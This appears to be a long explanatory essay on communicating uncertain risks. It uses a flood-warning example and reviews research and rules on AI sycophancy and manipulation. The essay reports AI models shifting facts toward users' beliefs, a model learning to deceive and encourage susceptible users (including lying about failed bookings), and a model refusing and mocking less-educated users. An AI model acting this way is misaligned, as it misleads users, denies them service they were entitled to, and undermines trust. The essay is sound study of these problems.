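If admitting uncertainty reduces trust even slightly, experts have to decide when it is worth that loss. Writing about the COVID-19 pandemic, Desmond describes a dilemma between getting people to act and being open about the science. Playing down uncertainty can prompt people to change their behavior, but the experts may then turn out to be wrong.

Caution about uncertain evidence can mislead people as badly as exaggeration. *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (2014), by Robert Keohane, Melissa Lane and Michael Oppenheimer, discusses an example. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was unsure how much the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica might add to sea level rise. The projections it reported were incomplete, and some readers may have underestimated the danger as a result.

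The three researchers proposed five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and stating how uncertain the conclusions are. They argued that some of these matter in themselves while others are only means to an end, and that scientists may trade them off against each other. For example, precision and relevance can conflict in a flood warning. A full table of river heights is more precise than "26% over your mortgage", but less useful to most householders.

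The "five rules for evidence communication", which Michael Blastland and several colleagues proposed in 2020, start from the speaker's aim:

- Inform people rather than persuade them.
- Offer balance, but not false balance.
- Disclose uncertainties.
- State how good the evidence is.
- Warn people about misinformation they may meet.

False balance means giving a weak claim the same weight as a strong one. An assistant doesn't have to take the claim that "this valley never floods" as seriously as the river record just because the householder believes it.

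Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested the five rules together by rewriting official messages promoting COVID-19 vaccines and nuclear power into balanced versions that followed them. Among the 1,959 people who read either version of the vaccine message, trust was about equal for both. Among the 1,034 who read about nuclear power, trust in the information was slightly higher for the balanced version, at 4.92 out of 7 compared with 4.70. In both experiments, people who were already skeptical of vaccines or nuclear power trusted the balanced version more. The most enthusiastic supporters of vaccines, about 14% of the sample, trusted the original, persuasive version slightly more.

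People trusted the persuasive message about nuclear power less, but it still won more support for a new plant, so a speaker who wants agreement may have a reason to break the rules. A householder who distrusts official warnings seems more likely to believe a balanced message, but may be less likely to flood-proof the house because of it. Kerr and colleagues note a possible middle course, a message that includes all the balanced information and still openly recommends something, but they didn't test one.

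In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the Cambridge philosopher Stephen John argues that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Figdor (2023) sets out the reasoning, but disagrees with it, in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*. On this reasoning, sincerity isn't what matters, because a spokesperson may properly report a scientific consensus that they personally doubt. Many people also misunderstand how science works, so they may reject well-supported conclusions if they see scientists being stubborn or arguing over methods.

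John's main example is the 2009 release of emails between climate scientists, one of which mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, agrees that the emails looked bad but showed nothing like fraud. *Lying increases trust in science* describes a related difficulty, that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. The paper concludes that the real solution is to teach people that science is fallible.

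According to Figdor, John accepts honesty as the default but would let institutions depart from it when the strict truth wouldn't get through to people. Institutions could then "well-lead" people, that is, guide them to a well-founded belief, for instance by giving a figure that is more precise than the evidence allows. An assistant that followed this advice might tell the householder "26%" without the range so that they accept the danger is real.

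John does set a limit, which is that experts must not engage in wishful speaking. They do this when they claim something the evidence doesn't establish because they want the benefits of people believing it. In his example, an epidemiologist calls a vaccine safe without enough evidence, to keep vaccination rates up. An assistant would be speaking wishfully if it said "nearly even odds" to get the householder to buy a barrier.

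Well-leading has a weakness under the cost-loss rule. The speaker can't know that a householder needs to believe only that "the danger is real" without knowing the householder's threshold. The missing range makes no difference to someone with a threshold of 5%, since even its low end is higher, but it might change the decision for someone with a threshold of 13.3% or 30%. A speaker who leaves the range out is guessing at the listener's costs and losses as well as at what the listener can understand.

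Experts have guessed badly before about how people will react to bad news. Moore recalls a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves.

Moore's other objections are practical. Well-leading can't work if the speaker admits to it, and it helps only when people already trust the speaker. If they don't, and then discover what the speaker left out, they trust the speaker even less. In *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, Kelsall also rejects the view that experts may lie or conceal things to preserve trust. Figdor adds that scientific institutions compete with many other sources for people's belief. She argues that sincerity, transparency and honesty matter most for institutions that can't take deference for granted.

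The householder who distrusts FEMA is in the position Moore and Figdor describe. The householder may be unable to judge a flood model, but Moore points out that people seldom judge experts alone. They rely on go-betweens, such as a newspaper, a campaign group or an elected representative. If the assistant gives the range and says the river record is short, the householder can ask a neighbor who builds bridges whether the answer makes sense.

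## Do assistants change the facts along with the framing?

An assistant that adapts its wording to a user may also change what it claims. It might tell a householder who says officials exaggerate floods that the risk is "fairly low", but tell a worried neighbor with the same kind of house that it is 26%. Researchers call this sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. In tests from 2025 and 2026, most leading assistants kept to well-established facts, but their opinions and choice of evidence shifted more. Few tests have covered uncertain forecasts.

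### Why approval rewards agreement

Developers train assistants partly by having raters compare replies. A reward model learns to predict which replies raters prefer, and training pushes the assistant toward replies that the model scores highly. Raters may prefer a reply because it is right or because it agrees with them, and the score doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed that replies matching a user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, and that training on these preferences sometimes made models less truthful in order to agree with users. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes that work and adds that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

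A slight preference for agreement among raters can have a large effect on an assistant. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time. A reward model that learns this will score agreement a little higher, and an assistant that always picks the higher-scoring reply will agree every time. Real training is less extreme, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same process, in which raters' comparisons produce a biased reward and training on that reward amplifies agreement.

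Later evidence suggests that raters are only part of the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between replies. In the dataset with the strongest preference for agreement, the winning reply was more agreeable than the losing one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In the dataset with the weakest preference, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on replies, voters also favored agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims, by 23 percentage points.

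Developers can also introduce the bias by using AI models as graders. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Its rules for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on rules promoting 20 such values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% under rules promoting the opposite values. The researchers chose values likely to cause trouble, so the result shows how a well-meant instruction can go wrong but doesn't measure how often that happens.

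### When some users are easier to please

Developers could also train on the thumbs-up that users give. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this with simulated users and a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement. Even when those few were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from background details and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sound advice.

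Standard sycophancy tests did not detect the change, since the model for which 2% of training users were susceptible scored about the same as before training. Removing bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings but backfired in a booking task, where the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking at all.

The susceptible users' profiles hinted that they were gullible, but the result held without that hint. Williams and colleagues also found that training on exploitable feedback made Gemma-2 models more harmful. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment in which 2% of users were susceptible.

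Training on real users' reactions has produced milder problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a chatbot trained to earn "Love" reactions began overusing phrases such as "bye, sending love!", and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in everyday use, notes that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The chatbots' developers decided against training directly on that signal. These are general bad habits rather than the targeting of particular users.

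### What happens when the assistant knows the user's views?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite wrongful agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The user's profile raised wrongful agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

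When given no user profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. The users were synthetic, so these rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory systems were more sycophantic than models that simply reread earlier conversations, and that extracting notes from the conversations was a main cause. A note such as "thinks the valley never floods" may keep a householder's belief but omit the doubts they expressed alongside it. However, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found no increase in sycophancy from memory profiles in GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

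Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) changed only the user's stated politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, they gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the user began with "As a conservative Republican", and rose to between 85% and 93% when the user began with "As a progressive Democrat". The rise was smaller than the fall, perhaps because the answers already leaned Democratic.

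More recent models do this too. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs et al., 2026) measured models' policy positions on a five-point scale. The gap between answers to self-described liberals and conservatives was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, and reached 1.48 among open models. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect. Changing only a term that can signal the user's politics, such as "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants", reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of comparisons for open models and 4.2% for closed ones.

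Most of these questions asked for opinions, and a model can give different opinions without changing any facts. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested both opinions and facts in 7,500 conversations with six assistants. Scripted users revealed their views in small talk before asking a question. On abortion, GPT-5.5 answered most users and leaned toward their side.

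On the climate change scale, the top score of 10 represented the scientific consensus that warming is serious and caused by humans. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 gave strong skeptics and strong believers answers that differed by less than 0.2 points. Grok 4.3 averaged 6.78 for strong skeptics and 8.35 for strong believers. About a quarter of its answers to skeptics called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Sycophancy can't be the whole explanation, because even strong believers got lower-scoring answers than users who had revealed nothing about themselves, for whom Grok averaged 9.64.

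The user's education and nationality have also affected factual answers. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that models endorsed more misconceptions when the user seemed less educated. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 by putting short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. All three were less accurate about common misconceptions when the user had little education or was not a native English speaker. Among highly educated users, Claude Opus did worse for Iranians, while the other two models hardly varied by country.

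Those models are now old. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that a user's education hardly affected newer models' answers, but the study measured opinions, so it doesn't show that the accuracy gap has closed.

### Probability, confidence, evidence and advice

When an assistant writes a flood warning, the probability it states, the confidence it expresses, the evidence it includes or the action it recommends could shift toward the householder's views. Researchers have measured some of these shifts much more than others.

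*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring whether assistants change a probability. The researchers asked models how likely something was, such as a particular ending to a negotiation, and asked again after the user had said what they believed. A user's belief may be evidence, so the researchers also attributed the same belief to a third person. If a model's estimate moved more when the belief was the user's, the extra movement would be sycophancy.

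All the models in the main comparison shifted their estimates toward the user's belief. If the householder said the house wouldn't flood, shifts of the same size would lower a 26% flood estimate to about 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 19% for GPT-4o mini and 17% for Llama 3.2 3B. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when a third person held the belief, so little of it was specific to the user, whereas all of Llama's was. These were small or older models, and none of the questions concerned a physical hazard.

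Evidence is hardest to find on changes in how confident the assistant sounds. An assistant could give two neighbors the same estimate of 26% but mention the range of 14% to 45% only to the one who wants a reason to doubt it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list matching the user's certainty as a form of sycophancy, but their main figures combine it with other forms. To measure it separately, researchers would have to compare the ranges and caveats that different users get with the same estimate.

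The evidence on omission is better. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people made economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, and said which way they were leaning before they talked to an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found a similar slant on average, with no sign that it was growing over time. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that on questions with no right answer, the main form of sycophantic reasoning was one-sidedness.

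Researchers have done some testing of whether assistants soften their recommendations for different users, but seldom by worldview. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) showed models real people's earlier conversations, then asked questions such as whether a symptom needed medical attention. Llama 3 gave Black and White users different answers to just under half of the medical questions, although the symptoms were the same. The researchers chose questions on which the model was uncertain, so the share would probably be lower for ordinary questions.

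An assistant may have good reason to soften a recommendation for a householder who would hate to lose the porch their father built, but softening it only because the householder sounds skeptical is sycophantic.

### Is it manipulation, flattery or error?

Suppose an assistant tells the householder 17% because they sounded skeptical. Nobody planned this, but it differs from an ordinary error because it depends on what the listener hopes to hear. Like flattery, it pleases the listener. People can often recognize a compliment, but the householder can't tell from "17%" alone that everyone else gets a higher number.

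Whether giving the householder the lower number is also manipulation depends on the account of manipulation. For Noggle, it is only if someone was trying to lead the householder astray. On Klenk's indifference account, it is if training favored the lower number because people liked it, whether or not it helped them see their reasons. Williams and colleagues looked for intent in the reasoning their model wrote before replying. That reasoning sometimes described plans to deceive users, supposedly for their own good. But such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it doesn't settle whether the model intended to deceive.

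Developers' intentions are easier to assess. A drift that nobody has noticed can fairly be called an error. But if tests reveal it and a developer keeps it because users rate the answers highly, the developer is at least reckless about misleading users, and Baron would count that recklessness as enough for manipulation.

### Do users end up further apart?

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how sycophancy could lead even perfectly rational users to different beliefs. The assistant picks examples that fit what each user already believes, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample.

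Suppose one neighbor thinks there is a 60% chance that their street is at high risk of flooding, and another thinks 40%. Of four relevant facts, two are twice as likely to be true of a high-risk street as of a safe one, and the other two are twice as likely to be true of a safe street. If both neighbors heard all four, the facts would cancel out and neither estimate would change. If each hears only the two that fit their leaning, the first neighbor's estimate rises to 86% and the second's falls to 14%. The gap between them grows from 20 points to more than 70, even though neither heard anything false.

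Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that this doesn't usually happen. Despite the slanted arguments, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no AI to talk to. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% expected the AI to drive people apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the AI more sycophantic, people converged less but still ended up no further apart than those without an AI. Users probably expected some flattery, allowed for it and learned from the rest. They also found the more sycophantic version less useful, so users don't always prefer an AI that agrees with them more.

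However, a leaning on an investment isn't a worldview. Participants also knew what they had just told the AI and could allow for its effect on the answers, whereas a householder who complained about officials in March and has since forgotten has no reason to do so in November. Extra sycophancy reduced the convergence, so a more balanced assistant might have brought people's views even closer together. The harm may therefore be that people learn less from the assistant than they could, even if their views don't move apart.

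### The cost of not adapting

An assistant can avoid agreeing with people by declining to take a position. In Timoneda's experiment, Gemma 4 never agreed with climate skeptics, but it took a position in only 52% to 58% of its answers to them, compared with at least 96% of its answers to everyone else. It therefore often didn't tell skeptics what scientists know.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found in 2024 that Claude Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language. It told one user that a question seemed outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village", although it could answer the same question for others.

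An assistant that gives everyone the same answer can fail too. It might tell the householder to buy federal insurance and explain at length why FEMA deserves their trust. This may all be accurate, but a householder who won't buy the policy, or can't afford it, still doesn't know whether raising the furnace would help.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* points out that models can personalize without being sycophantic, for example by recognizing a user's political views while also introducing other perspectives. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a task calls for factual correction. An assistant could combine the two by estimating the flood risk without the profile, then using the profile to choose examples and options. It would still need to check the profile for facts that affect the probability, such as "raised the ground floor in 2019,"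 while leaving attitudes such as "distrusts officials" out of the estimate.

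## What do developers' rules and the law allow?

OpenAI lets an assistant match its tone and examples to a householder, but the assistant may change the facts or drop the other side of an argument only if explicitly instructed to. European Union law bans manipulation by AI only when it is likely to cause significant harm. Both OpenAI's rules and EU law allow a truthful flood warning that mentions self-reliance. But a business that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model can tell it to persuade, possibly without the householder ever knowing.

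### Whose instructions count?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version gives most rules one of five levels of authority, which determine who can change them.

| Level | Who can change the rule | Example relevant to a flood warning |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Don't help manipulate the political views of particular people or groups |
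| System | OpenAI | Obey applicable laws |
| Developer | The business that builds a product on the model | That business's own instructions, such as "discuss only our policies" |
| User | The user or the business, by explicit instruction | Be objective, don't lie and don't flatter |
| Guideline | The user or the business, even without saying so | Express uncertainty and keep a professional tone |

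OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a December 2025 update that added principles for teenagers and an August 2026 update that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Such premises might include a householder's belief that officials flood the valley on purpose.

The difference between the last two levels matters most for adapting a warning. A user who asks the assistant to talk like a pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear, because the rule on swearing is only a guideline. Honesty and objectivity are user-level rules, so hints can't change them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that these defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and that an explicit instruction keeps any change visible to the user.

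The assistant can therefore match a householder's casual tone, but it can't lower its flood estimate because the householder complains about FEMA. If the householder says, "Give me only the case against flood-proofing," the assistant can do so, because the householder knows the case for it has been left out. In a similar example from OpenAI, a frustrated user doesn't want to hear both sides. The assistant mentions that its default is to give a balanced view, then agrees to use the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation.

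Expressing uncertainty is only a guideline, so an assistant might drop the range from a flood estimate because the householder seems impatient. But the rule against lying limits this, because it also forbids deliberately withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding, such as a range that includes the threshold at which the householder would flood-proof their home. OpenAI also advises assistants to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does.

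The same guideline discourages assistants from stating their confidence as a percentage unless asked. An assistant that applied this carelessly would give the kind of vague caveats that reduced trust most in the experiments on uncertainty. But OpenAI allows ranges for uncertain quantities, so an assistant can still give the householder a numerical range.

### Does emphasis count as steering?

Under the heading "Don't have an agenda", OpenAI tells an assistant never to steer a user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". OpenAI's examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints".

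The rule applies when an assistant uses the kinds of steering in these examples for its own agenda. It does not rule out all values framing, even though values framing is a form of emphasis. A ban on all emphasis would be impossible to follow.

One of OpenAI's examples comes close to a values-matched warning. A user who is fed up with their job plans to quit the next day and asks for help writing a resignation letter. In the approved reply, the assistant recalls that the user has said they want a stable income and are saving for a home, and warns that quitting could delay the down payment. OpenAI marks simply writing the letter as a violation. The assistant uses what it remembers of the user's priorities to explain why a risk matters, much as it would by telling the householder that a flood could leave them waiting for help.

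It is less clear what counts as an agenda of the assistant's "own". The phrase suggests selfish aims, such as earning money for OpenAI, but well-meant aims can be forbidden too. A separate root-level rule forbids any goal that doesn't follow from the assistant's instructions, and its examples include acting as an enforcer of morality. An assistant that decides the householder ought to flood-proof the house, and mentions independence because that will get them to do it, is pursuing a goal the householder never gave it.

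OpenAI also tells assistants to support users' thinking "without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions". When an assistant points out a conflict with a user's long-term goals, it should aim to make sure they understand each other, not to persuade the user. Once the user understands the concern, the assistant should respect their decision.

The most plausible reading is that an assistant may use values framing to explain a risk, but not to push the user toward a decision they haven't asked for help reaching. This applies regardless of who benefits, so an assistant would break the rule if it frightened the householder into buying a barrier for their own good. It could still mention independence once to make the consequences clear.

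The rule is hard to enforce because the same sentence can serve either purpose. The assistant's purpose is easier to judge from how it responds when the user disagrees. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the Earth is flat. In the approved reply, the assistant cites the scientific consensus that it isn't, "but I'm not here to persuade you!" An assistant that answered every refusal with another appeal to self-reliance would be hard to defend under this rule.

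### Keeping the facts the same

OpenAI's rule on sycophancy is more definite. For questions with an objective answer, the facts in a reply shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. The assistant may acknowledge why someone holds a view, but shouldn't change its position just to agree. So it should give two neighbors with the same kind of house the same figure, 26%, even if one thinks officials exaggerate.

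Under the rule on objectivity, when a subject has several significant viewpoints, the assistant should give the strongest arguments for each, with attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how good the evidence for it is.

These rules don't make clear whether an AI may cite only First Street to a householder who distrusts FEMA. Every statement might be true, but leaving out that FEMA agrees could count as a lie of omission. Naming both sources avoids the problem.

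OpenAI also discourages some guesses about users. In one example, a user wearing traditional clothing on video asks for dinner recipes. OpenAI considers it presumptuous to suggest recipes based on the culture the clothing seems to indicate. Inferring distrust of government from a rural address is a similar mistake, though OpenAI's example isn't about worldviews.

OpenAI promises that in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, personalization will never override rules above the guideline level. A complaint stored in memory can therefore make an answer less formal, but not less honest. OpenAI also lets users override objectivity by explicit instruction, which seems to conflict with this promise. The two are consistent if the promise covers only what the product does on its own, such as drawing on memory, and not what a user knowingly requests.

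OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to keep the same promise but doesn't require them to. The householder could therefore have different protections when asking the same model the same question in ChatGPT and on an insurer's website.

### When a user asks for persuasion

OpenAI's first Model Spec, introduced in 2024, included the default rule "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The October 2025 version is more permissive. If a user writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind," OpenAI wants the assistant to argue for taxes, for example by describing the public services they pay for. Replying that the user is entitled to their opinion counts as a violation. OpenAI explains in a note on the example that "most persuasion is permitted by request".

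A householder who asks the assistant to persuade them to flood-proof their home is making the same kind of request, so OpenAI's rules allow it to argue only one side. The rule on honesty still applies.

OpenAI is stricter about politics. A root-level rule forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. Its examples of forbidden content include a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, and posts that use young Britons' economic anxieties to stir up anti-government feeling. An assistant may still write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the speech is meant for a broad audience.

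The rule applies even when users ask for persuasion aimed at themselves. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is interested in AI and is thinking of voting for Candidate X, and he wants the assistant to change his view. In the approved reply, the assistant gives him neutral information on AI policy and on matters that might interest a parent, then makes the general case for the other candidate, without telling him why he, as a father, should reject Candidate X. OpenAI's reason is that anyone could otherwise get targeted propaganda by pretending to be its target.

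In the flood case, the assistant may appeal to the householder's love of independence to argue for raising the furnace, because that is a private decision about a house. If the town holds a vote on a levee tax and the householder says, "Talk me into voting yes," the assistant should give the general arguments and any neutral facts relevant to the house. It should not argue that a truly independent person would vote yes, because that would be tailored political persuasion.

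The political rule is broader than most philosophers' accounts of manipulation. It would probably prevent an assistant from writing the messages used in many moral reframing experiments, such as a case for same-sex marriage aimed at conservatives, even if they were entirely true and the writer was open about their purpose. OpenAI describes the rule as a cautious response to its models' growing ability to persuade and says it is looking for ways to allow more.

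People don't fully agree with OpenAI about where to draw such lines. OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and objectivity, and disagreements were concentrated in a few areas, including political content.

### When a business asks for persuasion

Suppose an insurance company builds a chat assistant on an OpenAI model and instructs it, "Persuade visitors to buy our flood policy, and appeal to their independence."

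The assistant could probably follow this instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so when a user asks for its opinion. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. In another example, a store tells its assistant to steer customers toward the store's own products. The rule against an agenda doesn't prevent this, because the aim belongs to the business, not the assistant. To the householder, however, it may matter little whether the agenda is the business's or the assistant's.

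An instruction to tell every visitor that the risk is "nearly even odds" is harder to judge. The rule against lying is only at user level, so a business can explicitly override it. In one example, OpenAI allows a company to have its assistant, Fred, conceal that it runs on GPT-4. But higher-level rules require assistants to obey the law and refuse to help with illicit behavior. Those rules take priority where inventing a flood risk to sell insurance is illegal, as it is in many places. A business that uses a model to mislead people may also break OpenAI's usage policies and lose access to the model.

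A sales pitch that is true but slanted falls between these cases. The insurer might have its assistant lead with the 45% at the top of the range, describe the mold in detail, and mention private flood defenses only if someone asks. OpenAI has a general commitment not to let people use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Whether this commitment covers the slanted pitch depends on the definition of manipulation, and the examples of the store and the affirmative action opponent suggest that OpenAI tolerates a good deal of slant.

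No business can override the root-level rule on preventing imminent harm. If the householder tells the insurer's assistant that water is coming under the door, the assistant should suggest safety precautions even if the insurer has told it to discuss only insurance policies.

OpenAI sets stricter rules for itself than for its customers. It promises never to use its own hidden instructions to intentionally make ChatGPT less objective. It also says it aims to optimize replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

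### How well do models follow the rules?

OpenAI says its models don't fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can lag behind changes in the rules, can accidentally teach the wrong behavior, and can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short test conversations to measure OpenAI models' compliance with 225 parts of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

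| Model | Replies that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models did better than GPT-4o, but the best one still failed about one test in nine. That model also graded the tests, which may have raised its score. The researchers did check the grading instructions against human judgments of sample replies.

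The tests included fewer than three conversations for each part of the Model Spec, so they give little evidence about any single rule. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the overall percentages too seriously, because the percentages don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it comes up in real use. Most of the conversations were simple and everyday, so they are a poor guide to how an assistant would treat a householder who has complained about officials for months.

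*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a broader audit by outside researchers, tested 16 models from six companies, using 20 prompts for each published rule. Its main measure was how often a company's model followed that company's own rules, with the same model acting as judge. Anthropic's model passed 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored below its own average on avoiding political manipulation, the rule closest to values framing.

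These percentages don't show which company's model was the most trustworthy, because each company had different rules. Google's rules came from Sparrow, an earlier dialogue system described in 2022, and the researchers applied them to a Gemini model. All the models are now old, and the failure rates don't represent ordinary conversations because the researchers chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad replies.

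Automated judges can misread rules too. OpenAI tells assistants to give only generic advice in dangerous situations and to admit their lack of training. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges failed several models for explaining how to do CPR, although CPR could have prevented the harm the rule addresses. A judge might similarly fail a flood warning for telling someone which road to take.

Neither set of results shows how often assistants use a householder's values to steer them. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, GovAI, an AI governance research organization, concludes more generally that there is some evidence on whether models follow their published rules, but with significant gaps.

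### Other developers' policies

Anthropic and Google also have rules on political influence and deception. In August 2025, Anthropic relaxed a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content in its usage policy. The revised policy still prohibits uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. The ban on targeting voters wouldn't cover the insurer's flood pitch, but it might cover a message that uses the householder's distrust of officials to win their vote on the levee.

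In November 2025, Anthropic described how it tests its Claude models for political even-handedness. It gives a model pairs of requests from opposing political sides and compares how well the model handles each. This test could detect an assistant that argues more carefully for one side than the other, but not one that is equally skilled at manipulating both.

Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI bars people from using its models to mislead others, including through deceptive claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks from advanced models. The addition covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm on a large scale. A single flood warning that appeals to independence is far below that threshold.

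### What does EU law prohibit?

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems, but not this ban.

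A practice is illegal under Article 5(1)(a) only if it has all of these elements:

1. **An AI system in use or on the market.** The ban covers companies that sell or supply a system as well as those that use one.
2. **A prohibited technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously notice, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
3. **Distorted behavior.** The technique aims to distort someone's behavior materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
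4. **A different decision.** As a result, the person decides something they otherwise wouldn't have.
5. **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act generally wouldn't apply to the householder in the flood example, who lives in the United States, so suppose the house is beside the Rhine in Germany instead. The assistant gives the 26% estimate and its range, and adds that a prepared household doesn't have to wait for help. The householder can see the appeal to independence and has the facts needed to assess it. The warning makes an informed decision easier and will probably lead the householder to raise the furnace. It therefore lacks the second, third and fifth elements, even if the householder wouldn't have acted without it.

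Most values-matched warnings fall outside the ban for the same reasons. The Act's introductory text adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, aren't in themselves harmful manipulation. In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

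An insurer's assistant that invented "nearly even odds" would be using a deceptive technique, and might well cause people to buy something they otherwise wouldn't. Whether it broke the Act would depend on the harm. An unnecessary policy costing €200 a year probably wouldn't be enough, but it might be enough if the assistant persuaded a retired couple to spend their savings on a useless barrier, or reassured people so effectively that they stayed in their homes during a flood.

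It's unclear whether the word "purposefully" applies to a system that learns to manipulate in training, as might happen if a company rewards its assistant for sales and never checks how it makes them. The Act covers systems that have the effect of distorting people's behavior as well as those with that objective, and its introductory text says that the company needn't intend to cause significant harm. The Commission's guidelines also recognize that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. So a company can't assume that it complies with the Act just because nobody told the assistant to manipulate anyone.

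It is less certain how the ban would apply to small harms spread across many people. If slanted wording cost each of a million householders €50, no individual would suffer much, but together they would lose €50 million. The Act mentions significant harm to a "group of persons", so one could argue that such losses count together. EU consumer law also prohibits misleading sales practices and doesn't require significant harm, so a regulator might find it easier to use against the insurer.

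## Which tests separate fair adaptation from manipulation?

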